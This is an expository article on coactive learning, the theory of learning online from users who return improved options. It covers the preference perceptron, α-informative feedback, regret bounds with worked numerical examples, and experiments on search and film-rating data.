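# Online learning from improved options: regret, noise and changing preferences

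## What does the learner see, and how is it judged?

Online learning is machine learning in which a system repeatedly makes a decision, gets a response and adjusts. With improvement feedback, each decision is a proposal to a person, such as a ranking of web pages, a path for a robot arm or a draft of a text. The person gives no score but responds with an option they consider better, which need not be the best available. The theory concerns how good the proposals become over time, and how much worse they are when people make mistakes, change their preferences or contradict themselves.

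The standard formal model is coactive learning. Its first version appeared in a 2011 workshop paper, and VideoLectures' *Online Learning with Implicit User Preferences* (2012) records a talk on the same line of work that Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gave at that year's workshops of the machine-learning conference NIPS. The conference paper *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) gave the basic algorithm and its guarantee. The journal paper *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) added further algorithms and many more experiments.

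### One round

Each round t begins with a context xₜ, such as a search query. The learner proposes an option yₜ, such as a ranked list of pages. The person then returns an option ȳₜ, and the learner updates before the next round.

Suppose a search engine shows the ranking [A, B, C, D] and the person clicks on B and D. From the clicks, one can infer that the person would have preferred [B, D, A, C], which puts the clicked pages first and keeps the others in their old order. The returned option is this reconstructed ranking, which the person never typed out. Whether such reconstructions really are improvements has to be tested, and Shivaswamy and Joachims did so on the recorded searches of sixteen students.

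In other applications the person supplies the option more directly. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) lets people correct the planned movements of two robots. A person could tap a better path in a ranked list on a touch screen, or move the arm by hand to shift a single point of the path, for example to keep a knife away from a flower. Users of writing and coding assistants do something similar when they fix a draft, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats the edits in deployment logs as training feedback for language models.

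Shivaswamy and Joachims explain why a person might return a better option but not the best one by modeling the person as boundedly rational. The person looks only through the options they happen to browse or query and returns the best one they find. A computer can sort thousands of pages in an instant, far more than the person can read, but it relies on the person to tell good pages from bad ones.

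### Scores, comparisons and corrections

A cardinal answer is a number on a scale, such as "this page is worth 7 out of 10". An ordinal answer gives only an order, such as "B is better than A". A returned option is ordinal because it implies that ȳₜ is better than yₜ, but not by how much.

Decent evidence suggests that people compare more accurately than they score. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon's crowdworking site Mechanical Turk, with 100 people on each, and randomly asked each person either for numbers or for comparisons between pairs. They then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both groups' errors in the same way. For distances between cities, 17% of the direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of those derived from numbers. For the ages of people in photographs, the error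 rates were much closer, at 13% and 17%. Direct comparisons were more accurate on all seven tasks. They were also faster, although some of the time saved may be because one comparison covers two items. However, a comparison carries only one bit of information, so a learner may need many of them.

The advantage does not carry over to every task. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had students judge machine translations. The students agreed almost as much on five-point scores (Krippendorff's α of 0.231, where 1 is perfect agreement) as on pairwise choices (0.239). Agreement on the scores rose to 0.282 after the researchers corrected for each rater's tendency to score high or low. The students found choosing only slightly easier than scoring, rating the ease of each at 5.7 and 4.8 on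 a ten-point scale.

Both experiments asked people to judge options that somebody else had supplied, which is different from making a better option. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that a translator who corrects a machine's output knows from the start that the new version should be better, whereas a judge comparing two plausible translations has to weigh fluency against faithfulness and terminology. They call the translator's preference reliable "by construction", as long as the translator does the job properly. Correcting an option may well take longer than giving it a star rating, but it is practical because translators, writers and searchers often make corrections anyway, for their own purposes.

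Asking a person for an improvement never demands more than asking for the best option, because anyone who can return the best option can return an improvement. It often demands far less. Jain and colleagues explain that to demonstrate an ideal movement of a robot arm with many joints, a person must specify the configuration of the whole arm at every moment, consistently in space and time. A person can improve an existing movement by dragging one bad point.

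Coactive learning joins several older models of online learning, which differ in the feedback the learner receives. The word "bandit" comes from the slot machine, where a gambler learns the payout only of the arm they pull. The table follows Shivaswamy and Joachims's comparison, using web search as the example.

| Kind of feedback | The learner chooses | The learner then sees | In web search |
|---|---|---|---|
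| Bandit | one option | a numerical reward for that option | a score for the ranking shown |
| Expert advice | one option | numerical rewards for all options | a score for every possible ranking |
| Dueling bandit | two options | which of the two won | the person's pick between two rankings |
| Coactive | one option | another option, meant to be better | the ranking implied by the clicks |

The dueling bandit is the setting closest to coactive learning. It is also motivated by the fact that numerical rewards are often unavailable, as the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) explains. In the classical version, described in *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022), the learner selects two of K options and observes a winner drawn at random, with a fixed or changing probability for each pair. The learner must find both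 options itself, whereas in coactive learning the person provides the second, which may be one the learner would not have tried.

### Utility and regret

To judge the proposals, the theory assumes that each option y in context x has a cardinal utility U(x, y) for the person, a number that says how good it is. The usual assumption is that this utility is linear:

U(x, y) = w⋆ · φ(x, y)

Here φ is the feature map, a known function that turns a context and an option into a list of numbers, and w⋆ is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The features may be complicated, so linearity restricts less than it first appears to, but somebody has to choose features that can express the person's taste. The learner does not know w⋆. In the version of Shivaswamy and Joachims, the person does not know it either, but can still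 recognise a better option.

For rankings, Shivaswamy and Joachims divide the features of the page at position i by log(i + 1), so that lower positions count for less, and add up the results for the top five pages. The learner can then find the highest-scoring ranking by scoring each page with its current weights and sorting the pages by score.

In a made-up example, four pages are described by two features, whether the page answers the question and whether it is recent. The hidden weights are 2 for answering the question and 1 for being recent. Page A is recent but does not answer the question, so it is worth 1. B answers it but is old, so it is worth 2. C has neither feature and is worth 0, while D has both and is worth 3. With logarithms to base 2, the values of the pages in positions one to four are multiplied by 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431.

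| Ranking | How it arises | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| [A, B, C, D] | the learner's proposal | 3.554 |
| [B, D, A, C] | clicks on B and D | 4.393 |
| [D, B, A, C] | the best ranking | 4.762 |
| [C, A, B, D] | a stray click on C | 2.923 |

The gap is the utility of the best option minus that of the proposal, here 4.762 − 3.554 = 1.208. The gain is the utility of the returned option minus that of the proposal, here 4.393 − 3.554 = 0.839. The person's clicks recovered most of the gap, but D should have come first.

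Regret is the gap accumulated over rounds. Summed regret adds up the gaps of all T rounds, and average regret divides that sum by T:

average regret = (1/T) Σₜ [U(xₜ, y⋆ₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)]

where y⋆ₜ is the best option in context xₜ. Shivaswamy and Joachims use the average, as do Jain and colleagues. Work on dueling bandits often quotes the sum: *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026), for instance, cites a bound that grows with √T. The two conventions are easy to reconcile. If summed regret grows like √T, average regret shrinks like 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds bring ten times the total loss and a tenth of the loss per round. An average that tends to zero means that the proposals become, on the whole, nearly as good as the best ones.

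Regret counts every round, including the early ones, when the proposals are poor. It depends only on what the learner proposes. If the service recommends film A and the person browses on and rents the better film B, the learner's regret is still calculated for A.

The learner is judged by its regret, though it never observes or computes it. In the mathematical analysis, a theorem shows that whatever the hidden weights w⋆ are, the average gap stays below a certain bound if the person's answers fit those weights well enough. In simulations, the experimenter knows w⋆ and can calculate the regret exactly. For a test on search data from Yahoo, Shivaswamy and Joachims obtained w⋆ by fitting weights to human relevance labels. With a live user, w⋆ is generally unknown, so the regret can't be calculated, and the bound is guaranteed only if the theorem's assumptions about that user are true.

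The bound must therefore depend on the scale of the utility. Doubling both hidden weights in the example would double the gap without changing any of the person's choices, so the learner cannot infer the scale from ordinal feedback.

Judging ordinal learning by cardinal utility raises a deeper worry. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm that sees only ordinal comparisons can always pick the language model a developer would most prefer. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while a second model is better on two other prompts by 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one. Coactive learning avoids this result by assuming that a single set of weights w⋆ picks out the best option in every context. A learner that had found those weights would never need to do worse on one query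 to do better on another. If the features are too poor for such weights to exist, the learner faces trade-offs between queries, and the strength of preferences matters again.

### How much better is better?

Knowing that each answer is an improvement is still too little for a guarantee. A person could return options that are better by a hair, for ever, while the learner's proposals remain far from the best. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore measure the gain against the gap. Feedback is strictly α-informative if, in every round,

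gain ≥ α × gap

for some fixed α greater than 0 and at most 1. With α = 1 the person always returns an option as good as the best. In the example the gain is about 69% of the gap, so the condition holds for any α up to 0.69.

Real people will sometimes fall short, and the second form allows for this with a slack ξₜ in each round:

gain ≥ α × gap − ξₜ

At α = 0.8, the clicks on B and D should have produced a gain of 0.966 but produced only 0.839, which leaves a slack of 0.127. The stray click on C yields a ranking worse than the proposal, with a gain of −0.631, so it needs a slack of 1.235 even at α = 0.5, where the required gain is 0.604. Giving no feedback can also require slack. If a person leaves [A, B, C, D] unchanged, the gain is zero and the slack at α = 0.5 is 0.604.

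The third form asks only that the condition hold on average over the person's possible answers in a round:

expected gain ≥ α × gap − ξ̄ₜ

If this person clicks on B and D three times out of four and on C otherwise, the expected gain is 0.471, or 39% of the gap. The feedback then satisfies the expected form at α = 0.39 with no slack, even though about one answer in four makes the ranking worse. Because the condition holds only in expectation, the guarantee covers expected regret, not the regret of each run.

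The two main papers define slack differently. In 2012 Shivaswamy and Joachims required it to be zero or positive, so it records only shortfalls. In 2015 they replaced the inequality with an equation, gain = α × gap − ξₜ, and let slack take either sign. At α = 0.5 the clicks on B and D have a slack of −0.235 under this definition, because they exceed the requirement. If the learner makes the same proposal twice and receives these clicks the first time and the stray click the second, the slacks add up to 1.235 under the older definition and 1.000 under the newer one. The negative slack from a good correction can therefore offset part of the positive slack from a bad one, which tightens the basic guarantee because it contains the sum of the slacks.

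With enough slack, any behaviour counts as α-informative, so the definition only measures how far a person departs from the ideal. A guarantee means little if the slacks are large. Their size also depends on the choice of α, because a more demanding α assumes larger improvements and more of the person's answers fall short.

That choice doesn't have to be made before learning starts, because the guarantee holds for every α between 0 and 1, with the slacks worked out accordingly, and the algorithm doesn't use α. The preference perceptron, the simplest coactive learner, updates its weights by adding the features of the returned option minus those of the proposal. In the example, that difference is 0.569 for answering the question and −0.300 for being recent. The learner isn't given the gain of 0.839 or the gap of 1.208, and its first update lowers the weight on recent pages, even though this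 person likes them.

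## How can a learner reach high utility without ever observing one?

The first update in the search example lowered the weight on recent pages, although the person likes recent pages. The update was still useful, because multiplying its two entries by the hidden weights and adding the results gives 2 × 0.569 − 1 × 0.300, or about 0.84, which is the gain from the person's clicks. With a linear utility, the product of every update with the hidden weights w⋆ equals the gain. A better option therefore raises the product of the learned and hidden weights, even if it moves some individual weights in the wrong direction.

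Shivaswamy and Joachims trace this idea to Polyak and Tsypkin, who wrote in 1973 about methods that improve a solution step by step. Such a method can work without knowing the direction of steepest improvement, as long as the directions it follows have a positive inner product with that direction on average. A person who returns better options supplies such directions without ever stating a utility.

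### The algorithm

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2011), in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback*, first stated the preference perceptron. It starts with all weights at zero, w₁ = 0, and repeats four steps in each round t:

1. Observe the context xₜ.
2. Propose the option yₜ with the highest current score wₜ · φ(xₜ, y).
3. Receive the person's option ȳₜ.
4. Set wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ).

The learner has nothing to tune. Most online algorithms need a step size, but here doubling every update would only double every score and leave the proposals unchanged. The learner also doesn't need to know the number of rounds in advance.

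The preference perceptron is named after the perceptron, a classic algorithm that sorts examples into classes and adjusts its weights after each mistake. The standard perceptron must be given the correct class, whereas the preference perceptron can learn from any better option. The standard analysis counts mistakes, while Shivaswamy and Joachims bound the utility lost, which is smaller for a slightly inferior proposal than for a terrible one.

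### A run with three options

Suppose the same three options are available in every round, with feature vectors a = (1, 0), b = (0.7, 0.7) and c = (0, 1). The hidden weights are (0.6, 0.8), so a is worth 0.6, c is worth 0.8, and b is the best option, worth 0.98.

| Round | Weights before | Scores of a, b, c | Proposal | Returned | Gain | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | a | c | 0.20 | 0.38 |
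| 2 | (−1, 1) | −1, 0, 1 | c | b | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.7) | −0.3, 0.28, 0.7 | c | b | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4, 0.56, 0.4 | b | b | 0 | 0 |

All scores are equal in round 1, and the learner happens to pick a. The person returns c, which is better but not the best. The update then overshoots, giving the first feature a weight of −1 when the person values it at 0.6. In round 2 the learner proposes c and the person corrects it to b, but c still scores 0.7 against b's 0.28, so the person has to make the same correction in round 3. From round 4 the learner proposes b. If the person keeps accepting it, the weights stay the same and the summed regret remains 0.74.

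The final weights, (0.4, 0.4), differ from the hidden weights, even after rescaling. They give a and c the same score, although the person prefers c. This does no harm while b is available, since regret depends only on the option the learner ranks first. If b became unavailable, the learner might well propose a and need another correction.

### Why the regret must fall

The proof tracks the length of the learned weight vector and its inner product with the hidden weight vector. If the gains stayed large, the inner product would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. But it can grow no faster than the length, which grows at most like the square root of the number of rounds. The gains must therefore shrink on average, and if each gain is a decent share of the gap, the gaps must shrink too.

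Write ‖w‖ for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and let R be the greatest length that any feature vector can have. Expanding the square of the updated weights gives

‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² + 2 wₜ · (φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ)) + ‖φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ)‖²

The middle term is zero or negative. The learner proposed yₜ because it had the highest score under wₜ, so the returned option cannot score higher under those same weights. The last term is at most 4R², because two vectors of length at most R are at most 2R apart. The squared length therefore grows by at most 4R² a round, and after T rounds

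‖w_{T+1}‖ ≤ 2R√T

In the run, the squared length rises from 0 to 2, then falls to 0.58 and 0.32. It falls in rounds 2 and 3 because the corrections go against the learner's current estimate, which makes the middle term strongly negative.

Next comes the product with the hidden weights. It starts at zero, and each update adds that round's gain:

w_{T+1} · w⋆ = Σₜ [U(xₜ, ȳₜ) − U(xₜ, yₜ)]

The equation holds even though the learner can't compute either side. In the run, the left side is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the gains add up to 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.18 + 0 = 0.56.

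The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a basic fact about vectors, states that the product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths. Hence

Σₜ gainₜ ≤ ‖w⋆‖ ‖w_{T+1}‖ ≤ 2R‖w⋆‖√T

The argument so far does not depend on the quality of the answers, so the inequality would hold even if the person answered at random or maliciously. The sum of gains is the learner's regret measured against the person's answers instead of the best options. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) bounds the same kind of sum by a quantity that depends on how far those answers fall short of the best options and does not otherwise grow with T.

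The person's reliability matters only in the last step. α-informative feedback means that each gain equals α times the gap, minus the slack ξₜ. Substituting this into the inequality gives

α Σₜ gapₜ − Σₜ ξₜ ≤ 2R‖w⋆‖√T

and dividing by αT gives the theorem:

average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) Σₜ ξₜ + 2R‖w⋆‖ / (α√T)

The first term, the mean slack divided by α, accounts for answers that fall short of the required improvement. Without slack, only the second term remains, and it halves when the number of rounds quadruples. Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. The bound holds even if the context, such as a query, is different in every round. The number of features affects the bound only through R and ‖w⋆‖.

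In the run, R and ‖w⋆‖ are both 1. The answers satisfy the condition at α = 0.5 without any slack, but only narrowly in round 1, where the required gain is 0.19 and the actual gain is 0.20. For T = 4 the bound on summed regret is 2 × √4 / 0.5 = 8, more than ten times the actual 0.74. The bound is also uninformative here, because even a learner that proposed a in all four rounds would lose only 1.52. It doesn't fall below the loss from that worst case until round 111.

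Most of the excess comes from the first step of the proof, which allows the weights to reach a length of 4 when their actual length is 0.57. At α = 1, the answer in round 1 has a slack of 0.18 and the others have none, which lowers the bound somewhat, to 0.18 + 4 = 4.18. The theorem holds for every α at once, so the smallest of these bounds applies.

The proof also assumes the learner can find the option with the highest current score. Sorting is enough for rankings, but an exact search may be infeasible for some planning problems. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, extend the analysis to such problems, where the expert may also make only small local improvements. They measure the expert's effort and prove bounds on its average for the same perceptron.

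### Feedback that is better only on average

If the answers are α-informative only in expectation, the same bound holds for the expected regret, with the expected slacks in place of the actual ones. The proof needs little change. The squared length still grows by at most 4R² a round, whether or not the answer is good. The expected product with w⋆ now equals the sum of expected gains. The proof also needs Jensen's inequality, which bounds the expected length by the square root of the expected squared length.

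Jain and colleagues extend this result to robot movements, where the utility has two blocks of weights. They join the blocks into one vector, and the same proof applies.

### Updating less often

A busy search engine may be unable to update after every query. In the batch version, the learner keeps its weights fixed for k rounds and then adds all k feature differences at once. Its bound is the same except that the second term is √k times larger:

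average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) Σₜ ξₜ + 2R‖w⋆‖√k / (α√T)

The factor comes from the length of the weight vector. One batch can move the vector by up to 2Rk, which adds at most 4R²k² to its squared length. There are T/k batches, so the total is at most 4R²kT instead of 4R²T. A learner that updates every 50 rounds therefore needs 50 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret as one that updates every round.

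### Multiplying instead of adding

The exponentiated preference perceptron suits people who care about only a few of many features. It starts with N equal weights that sum to one. After each answer, it multiplies each weight by an exponential factor, which is above one if its feature is stronger in the returned option and below one if it is weaker. It then rescales the weights to sum to one again. Unlike the additive version, it needs a step size, which Shivaswamy and Joachims set using the number of rounds and the largest possible feature value S.

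If the hidden weights are also non-negative and add up to one, the part of the average regret that does not come from slack is of order S log(N) / (α√T). To see when this is an advantage, take 700 features with values between −1 and 1. A feature vector can then have a length of √700, or about 26. If the person cares about only one feature, ‖w⋆‖ is 1, so the product R‖w⋆‖ in the additive bound is also about 26, while the natural logarithm of 700 is only 6.6. If the person cares equally about all 700 features, R‖w⋆‖ is 1 and the additive version has the better bound. (These figures leave out the constants.)

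To allow for features that the person dislikes, the learner can include each feature twice, once with its sign reversed. Both kinds of update also appear in online inverse linear optimization, the special case in which the person always returns the best option. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) credits Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider with summed regret of order √T for both, a bound that later methods improved.

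### Why a more general argument fails

Coactive learning resembles other online learning problems, so its guarantee might follow from a general theorem. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) aimed to handle many kinds of correction to a robot with one method. A teacher might supply a better action, choose between two actions or give an instruction such as "avoid doors".

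The method turns each correction into a loss that the learner can calculate, then replaces that loss with a convex (bowl-shaped) one that is at least as large. A standard online algorithm keeps the learner's total convex loss within order √T of the total for the best fixed weights. If the total for the best fixed weights is at most of order √T, so is the learner's. Under two further assumptions about how the calculated loss relates to the teacher's true loss, the summed regret is then of order √T/α.

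For coactive learning the natural loss is 1 when the proposal differs from the returned option and 0 when it does not. Schmittle and colleagues replace it with

1 + w · (φ(xₜ, yₜ) − φ(xₜ, ȳₜ))

The argument fails because even the hidden weights can have a large total loss. Their loss in a corrected round is 1 minus the gain, and the gains add up to at most order √T, so if the person makes a correction in every round, the total loss is close to T. In the run with three options, the hidden weights have losses of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.82 in the three corrected rounds. Longer weights can have smaller losses. For example, (3, 4), which is five times the hidden weights, would have losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.1. But if the corrections never stop, the length needed to bring the total near zero grows at least like √T, and the standard algorithm's guarantee weakens in proportion to that length. For weights of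 limited length, the total loss stays of order T, and the bound on summed regret becomes (T + √T)/α, up to a constant. This bound is vacuous, because a learner that never improved would also have summed regret of order T.

The linear structure saves the guarantee, because one can compare the learner's loss with that of the hidden weights round by round. The 1s then cancel, leaving

gainₜ + wₜ · (φ(xₜ, yₜ) − φ(xₜ, ȳₜ))

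The second part is never negative, again because the learner proposed the option with the highest score. The sum of gains is therefore no larger than the difference between the two total losses, and a standard algorithm keeps that difference to order √T. In the run, the learner's losses are 1, 2 and 1.42, or 4.42 in total, against 2.44 for the hidden weights. The difference of 1.98 is larger than the sum of gains, 0.56.

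Schmittle and colleagues recover the √T rate slightly differently. They differentiate the replacement loss, which removes the constant 1 and gives exactly the perceptron's update, and then follow the original coactive proof without the slack. The general method still gives the right algorithm, but its proof fails because it requires fixed weights with almost no total loss, and no weights of limited length can achieve that when the person keeps making corrections.

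### Simulations with perfectly consistent people

To test the algorithm, Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated people whose hidden weights they knew. One set of experiments used search data from Yahoo. The public release has two datasets, which together contain 36,000 queries, 883,000 documents and 700 features (Chapelle and Chang, 2011). The human relevance ratings used to fit w⋆ run from 0 to 4. After each proposed ranking, the simulated person went down the list until they found five pages that, once moved to the top, made the answer strictly α-informative. The researchers averaged the results over twenty random orders of the queries.

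The other set of experiments used MovieLens, a collection of a million ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 users. The researchers used half of the users to compute feature vectors for the films. For each of the remaining 3,020, they fitted hidden weights to the person's ratings and then had the learner recommend one film at a time. The simulated person returned the worst film that still satisfied the α condition, or accepted the recommendation if it was already the best film left. After each round, the researchers removed the recommended and returned films from the pool.

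In both settings the average regret fell towards zero at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and much of the fall came within the first tens or hundreds of rounds. The theorem's bound on regret is ten times as high at α = 0.1 as at α = 1, but the actual differences were far smaller. On the search data this is partly because the simulated person moved five pages to the top, which often produced a much larger improvement than α = 0.1 required. The film experiment is a stricter test because the person there made the smallest improvements the condition allowed, and α made a clearer difference.

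In the film results, regret may fall somewhat even without learning, because the best remaining film gets worse as good films leave the pool. This matters less when comparing algorithms, since they all face a shrinking pool.

The researchers also tested feedback that was better only on average. They mixed the usual improvement with five randomly generated answers, giving the random ones as much probability as they could while keeping the feedback α-informative in expectation at α = 0.5. Regret still converged to zero, and after many rounds it was nearly the same as with consistent answers at α = 0.5.

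Updating only once every k rounds, with k set to 10, 20 or 50, slowed learning by substantially less than the factor of √k in the bound, which is about 7 for k = 50. A high-traffic service could therefore probably update in batches without much harm.

With the step size from the theorem, the exponentiated version behaved almost identically to the additive version, because multiplying by an exponential is nearly the same as adding when the step is very small. With a larger step size that shrinks over time, for which there was no guarantee, it did slightly better in the early rounds and about equally well later in most cases.

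### Comparison with a retrained ranking SVM

Shivaswamy and Joachims compared the perceptron's simple update with a ranking SVM (support vector machine) to see whether storing all the answers and fitting a model to them would work better. A ranking SVM is a standard method that fits weights to a whole collection of pairs so that the better option in each pair scores higher. In each round, the SVM made a proposal, received an answer and stored both as a training pair.

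Retraining the SVM after every answer would have taken far too long, so the researchers retrained it only when the collection of pairs had grown by 10%. Once there were 50 pairs, they also chose the SVM's main setting anew at each retraining by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the remaining fifth, five times over. The SVM is retrained about 56 times as the collection grows from 50 pairs to 10,000.

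With noise-free answers at α = 0.5, the perceptron did much better than the SVM on the MovieLens film data and about equally well on web search. A second comparison used noisy answers. On web search, the simulated person took the top ten pages and moved the five with the highest human ratings to the top. No linear utility fits those ratings exactly, so the answers were not fully consistent with any w⋆. On MovieLens, the person went by whole-number ratings and returned a film rated just above the recommended one. The perceptron had significantly lower regret than the SVM over most of the range on both datasets, although its regret on web search levelled off above zero.

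The perceptron was also much faster than the SVM. It took about 20 minutes on one ordering of the search queries, while the SVM took about 20 hours. The difference was smaller on MovieLens, where the perceptron took 125 seconds per user and the SVM took 260. In the 2011 version of the search experiment, the perceptron took around 30 minutes. Shivaswamy and Joachims attributed most of that time to inefficient reading and writing of data in Python, so the update itself must have taken very little time.

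The comparison doesn't show that the perceptron uses each answer better than an SVM could. The SVM used old weights between retrainings, and Shivaswamy and Joachims acknowledge that retraining it more often might have improved it. The SVM's assumptions may also not fit this setting. Methods that learn from pairs typically assume that the examples are independent draws from one fixed source, but here each pair depends on what the learner had just proposed. The perceptron's guarantee doesn't rely on that assumption.

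## How fast can regret fall when every correction is an improvement?

With strictly α-informative feedback, the preference perceptron guarantees a summed regret of at most 2R‖w⋆‖√T / α. This bound grows with the number of rounds, T, even though the person never makes a mistake. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that no algorithm can beat this rate in general, but their proof needs as many features as rounds. With a fixed number of features, later algorithms do much better, and the newest ones keep the total loss below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds there are.

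### The lower bound

In the proof, the learner faces an unrelated question in every round. Each round has two options, each described by T features. In round t, the options' feature vectors are zero except in entry t, which is +1 for one option and −1 for the other. Each of the T hidden weights is either +1/√T or −1/√T, so the weight vector has length 1.

The learner cannot infer the sign of weight t from earlier rounds, so an adversary can always choose the sign that makes the learner's proposal wrong. The person then returns the other option, which is the best one, so the feedback is perfect (α = 1). Each mistake adds 2/√T to the regret. Over T rounds the summed regret is 2√T and the average is 2/√T, which equals the perceptron's bound for R = ‖w⋆‖ = 1. Randomising the proposals can at most halve this regret, because if the signs are drawn by coin flips, any learner is wrong half the time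 on average and has an expected summed regret of √T.

For T = 100, the hidden weights are ±0.1 and the learner loses 20 in total. For T = 10,000, they are ±0.01 and it loses 200. These weights describe two different people. The second person's preferences cover a hundred times as many features and are much weaker for each. No single person in this construction makes the regret grow like √T forever, because with n features the adversary runs out of new questions after n rounds, when the learner has lost 2√n. The construction therefore does not rule out faster rates once there are more rounds than features.

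### Losses that discount small gaps

In 2015, Shivaswamy and Joachims found one faster rate by defining the loss as a convex function of the gap instead of the gap itself. The function may change from round to round, and the learner knows only a limit on its slope. Their convex preference perceptron adapts online gradient descent, taking smaller steps over time and moving the weights back into a bounded set after each update. With error-free feedback, its average loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of order 1/√T.

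The rate improves to log(T)/T if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola, as the squared gap does. This case uses a second-order perceptron, which adapts the online Newton step of Hazan, Agarwal and Kale (2007) and scales each update by past feedback.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because squaring makes small gaps much smaller. In the construction above, the T gaps of 2/√T have squares that add up to 4, however large T is. But for the same reason, the guarantee is weak for ordinary regret. If the squared gaps add up to log T, the gaps themselves can still add up to √(T log T). In the experiments, however, ordinary utility regret also seemed to fall at the logarithmic rate, which Shivaswamy and Joachims left unexplained.

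### When the person returns the best option

A likely explanation comes from research on online inverse linear optimization, where every answer is the best option. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical resident who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the attending physician chooses. The resident never learns how the physician weighs efficacy against side effects or cost.

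The methods that improved on the √T regret of Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider (2017) used each answer to rule out part of the space of possible weights. If the person returns ȳₜ instead of yₜ, the hidden weights must score ȳₜ at least as high as yₜ, so the method can discard every weight vector that scores it lower. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel tracked the remaining region and estimated the weights by the centre of a sphere enclosing it, which gave regret of order n⁴ log T for n features. Gollapudi and colleagues (2021) used the region's centre of mass instead and reduced this to order n log T.

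Both methods slow down because each correction adds a boundary to the region. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, obtained n log T regret without storing the region. Their learner uses the online Newton step, and its computation per round does not grow with the number of rounds played.

Sakaue and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order n, which is consistent with the √n above because it uses a different scale. They fix the largest possible difference in value within a round and let the feature vectors grow longer as n increases. Each of the first n rounds then adds the same amount of regret, so the total is of order n. If the features and weights have length at most 1, each round adds only 1/√n on average and the total is √n. The bound of order n is also consistent with the √T guarantee, because that guarantee is proportional to the length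 of the feature vectors.

### The online Newton step

Δₜ is the feature vector of the returned option minus that of the proposal. The preference perceptron adds Δₜ to its weights. The online Newton step also keeps an n × n matrix that records how often and how strongly past corrections pointed in each direction. It multiplies Δₜ by the inverse of this matrix, so it takes longer steps in directions where past corrections were few or weak. It then projects the weights back into a bounded set, using the same matrix to measure distance.

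The analysis assigns each round the loss

rₜ = (w⋆ − wₜ) · Δₜ = gainₜ + wₜ · (φ(xₜ, yₜ) − φ(xₜ, ȳₜ))

The second part is never negative, as before, so a bound on the total of the rₜ also limits the total gain.

Gradient descent can only guarantee that this total is of order √T. To do better, Sakaue and colleagues apply the Newton step to a curved loss,

ℓₜ(w) = −η (w − wₜ) · Δₜ + η² [(w − wₜ) · Δₜ]²

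where η is a small positive number. This loss is zero at the learner's weights and −ηrₜ + η²rₜ² at the hidden weights. For curved losses of this kind, the Newton step keeps the learner's total within C n log T of the total for any fixed weights, where C is a constant. Comparing the learner with the hidden weights gives

η Σₜ rₜ − η² Σₜ rₜ² ≤ C n log T

The squares could in principle cancel the first sum. But if every rₜ lies between 0 and some limit B, then rₜ² is at most B rₜ. With η = 1/(5B), the squares cancel at most a fifth of the first sum, and

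Σₜ rₜ ≤ (25/4) C B n log T

*Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) gives a simpler algorithm that drops the projection, which is often the slowest step. The projection is unnecessary because rescaling the weights doesn't change which option scores highest. Like the perceptron, the learner adds up the differences Δₜ in a vector z, but it scores options with A⁻¹z instead of z. The matrix A starts as λ times the identity matrix, with λ > 0, and each correction adds the outer product of Δₜ with itself.

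The proof starts, like the perceptron's, from the fact that w⋆ · z equals the sum of the gains, here called S. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, with lengths measured by A, then gives

S² ≤ (λ‖w⋆‖² + Σₜ gainₜ²) × H

Here H is the logarithm of the factor by which the corrections have increased the determinant of A. It grows at most like n log T, because repeated corrections in the same direction add less and less to the logarithm. If every gain lies between 0 and B, the sum of squared gains is at most BS. The total S is then limited by roughly the square root of BSH, which is possible only if S itself is at most about BH. Solving exactly gives

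S ≤ BH + ‖w⋆‖√(λH)

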